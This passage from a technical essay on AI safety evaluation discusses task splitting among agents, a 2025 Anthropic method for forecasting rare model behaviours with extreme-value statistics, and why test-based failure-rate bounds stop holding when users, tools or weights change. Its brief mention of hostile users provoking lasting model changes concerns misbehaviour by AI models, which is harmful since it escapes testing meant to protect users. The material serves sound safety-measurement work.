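The same calculation applies to dividing up a long task. *on economics of a s i agents*, a forum post that builds on the work of Ord and Hamilton, argues that each fresh agent restarts from a high initial failure rate. For example, a 27-hour task with a 50% chance of success could be split among 27 fresh agents, who each work for an hour and must all succeed. If the hazard really falls within a task, with k = 0.6, the chance of success drops to 7.5%. If the hazard rises, with k = 1.5, the chance increases to 88%.

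If the falling curve comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, splitting does not lower the chance of success, which stays at 50% because the hazard within each task is constant. Whether splitting does harm therefore depends on which explanation of METR's curve is right. The only direct evidence on this question favours resets. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. In practice, somebody would have to know that the value handed over was correct.

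### Forecasting from rare near misses

Counting events wastes information, because a session without an event may still have come close to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in reply. For many queries this probability is tiny but measurable, even if no sampled reply shows the behaviour. The method fits a curve from extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest values, to the highest probabilities in a test set, then extends the curve to estimate the highest probability among the many more queries in a deployment.

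As a made-up example, suppose the worst query in a sample of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst in 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A test that drew one reply to each of the 10,000 queries would almost certainly not elicit the behaviour, and the 3/n rule would then give only an upper bound of 0.03% on its rate. Yet if the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million queries would elicit the behaviour one time in ten.

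The method's weak point is its assumption that the pattern continues. The largest probabilities in the test have to come from the part of the distribution where the curve applies, and the test queries have to resemble the ones that users will send. The paper suggests testing the fit of each curve and drawing test queries from past usage. It also compares the method with searching for a query that triggers the behaviour. Such a search can find cases too rare to matter, and it can miss others if it covers the wrong kinds of queries.

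For long conversations, the natural query would be the whole context so far. The test set would then have to include contexts as long as those in deployment, so the method would still require long runs.

### Changed users, tools and weights

All these forecasts assume that the process in deployment is the same as the one tested. Suppose one test user in 10,000 is hostile, and a hostile user causes a lasting change in 10% of sessions. The overall rate is then 0.001%, and there is a 90% chance that 10,000 test sessions will show no lasting change, which gives an upper limit of 0.03%. That limit is correct for the test population, but if hostile users make up 1% of the public, the rate in deployment is 0.1%, more than three times the limit. A published method for provoking the change could also push the rate above the limit overnight.

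Adding a tool creates states that no earlier test run could have reached, and new weights replace every entry in the transition matrix. Earlier test results apply to the new process only if there is a known bound on how much it differs from the old one. If the probability of every possible set of sessions differs by at most d between the two processes, the rate of any event can rise by at most d, so the upper limit on that rate goes from 3/n to 3/n + d.

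When the weights change, small changes add up over the tokens, as in the earlier bound for blocks of tokens. If no context's next-token distribution moves by more than δ, then d is at most δ times the number of tokens. A million clean sessions give a limit of 0.0003%. For this bound to keep d that small over sessions of 10,000 tokens, δ must be at most 3 in 10 billion. Any update meant to change a model's behaviour will exceed that, so the developer has to test the new model again.
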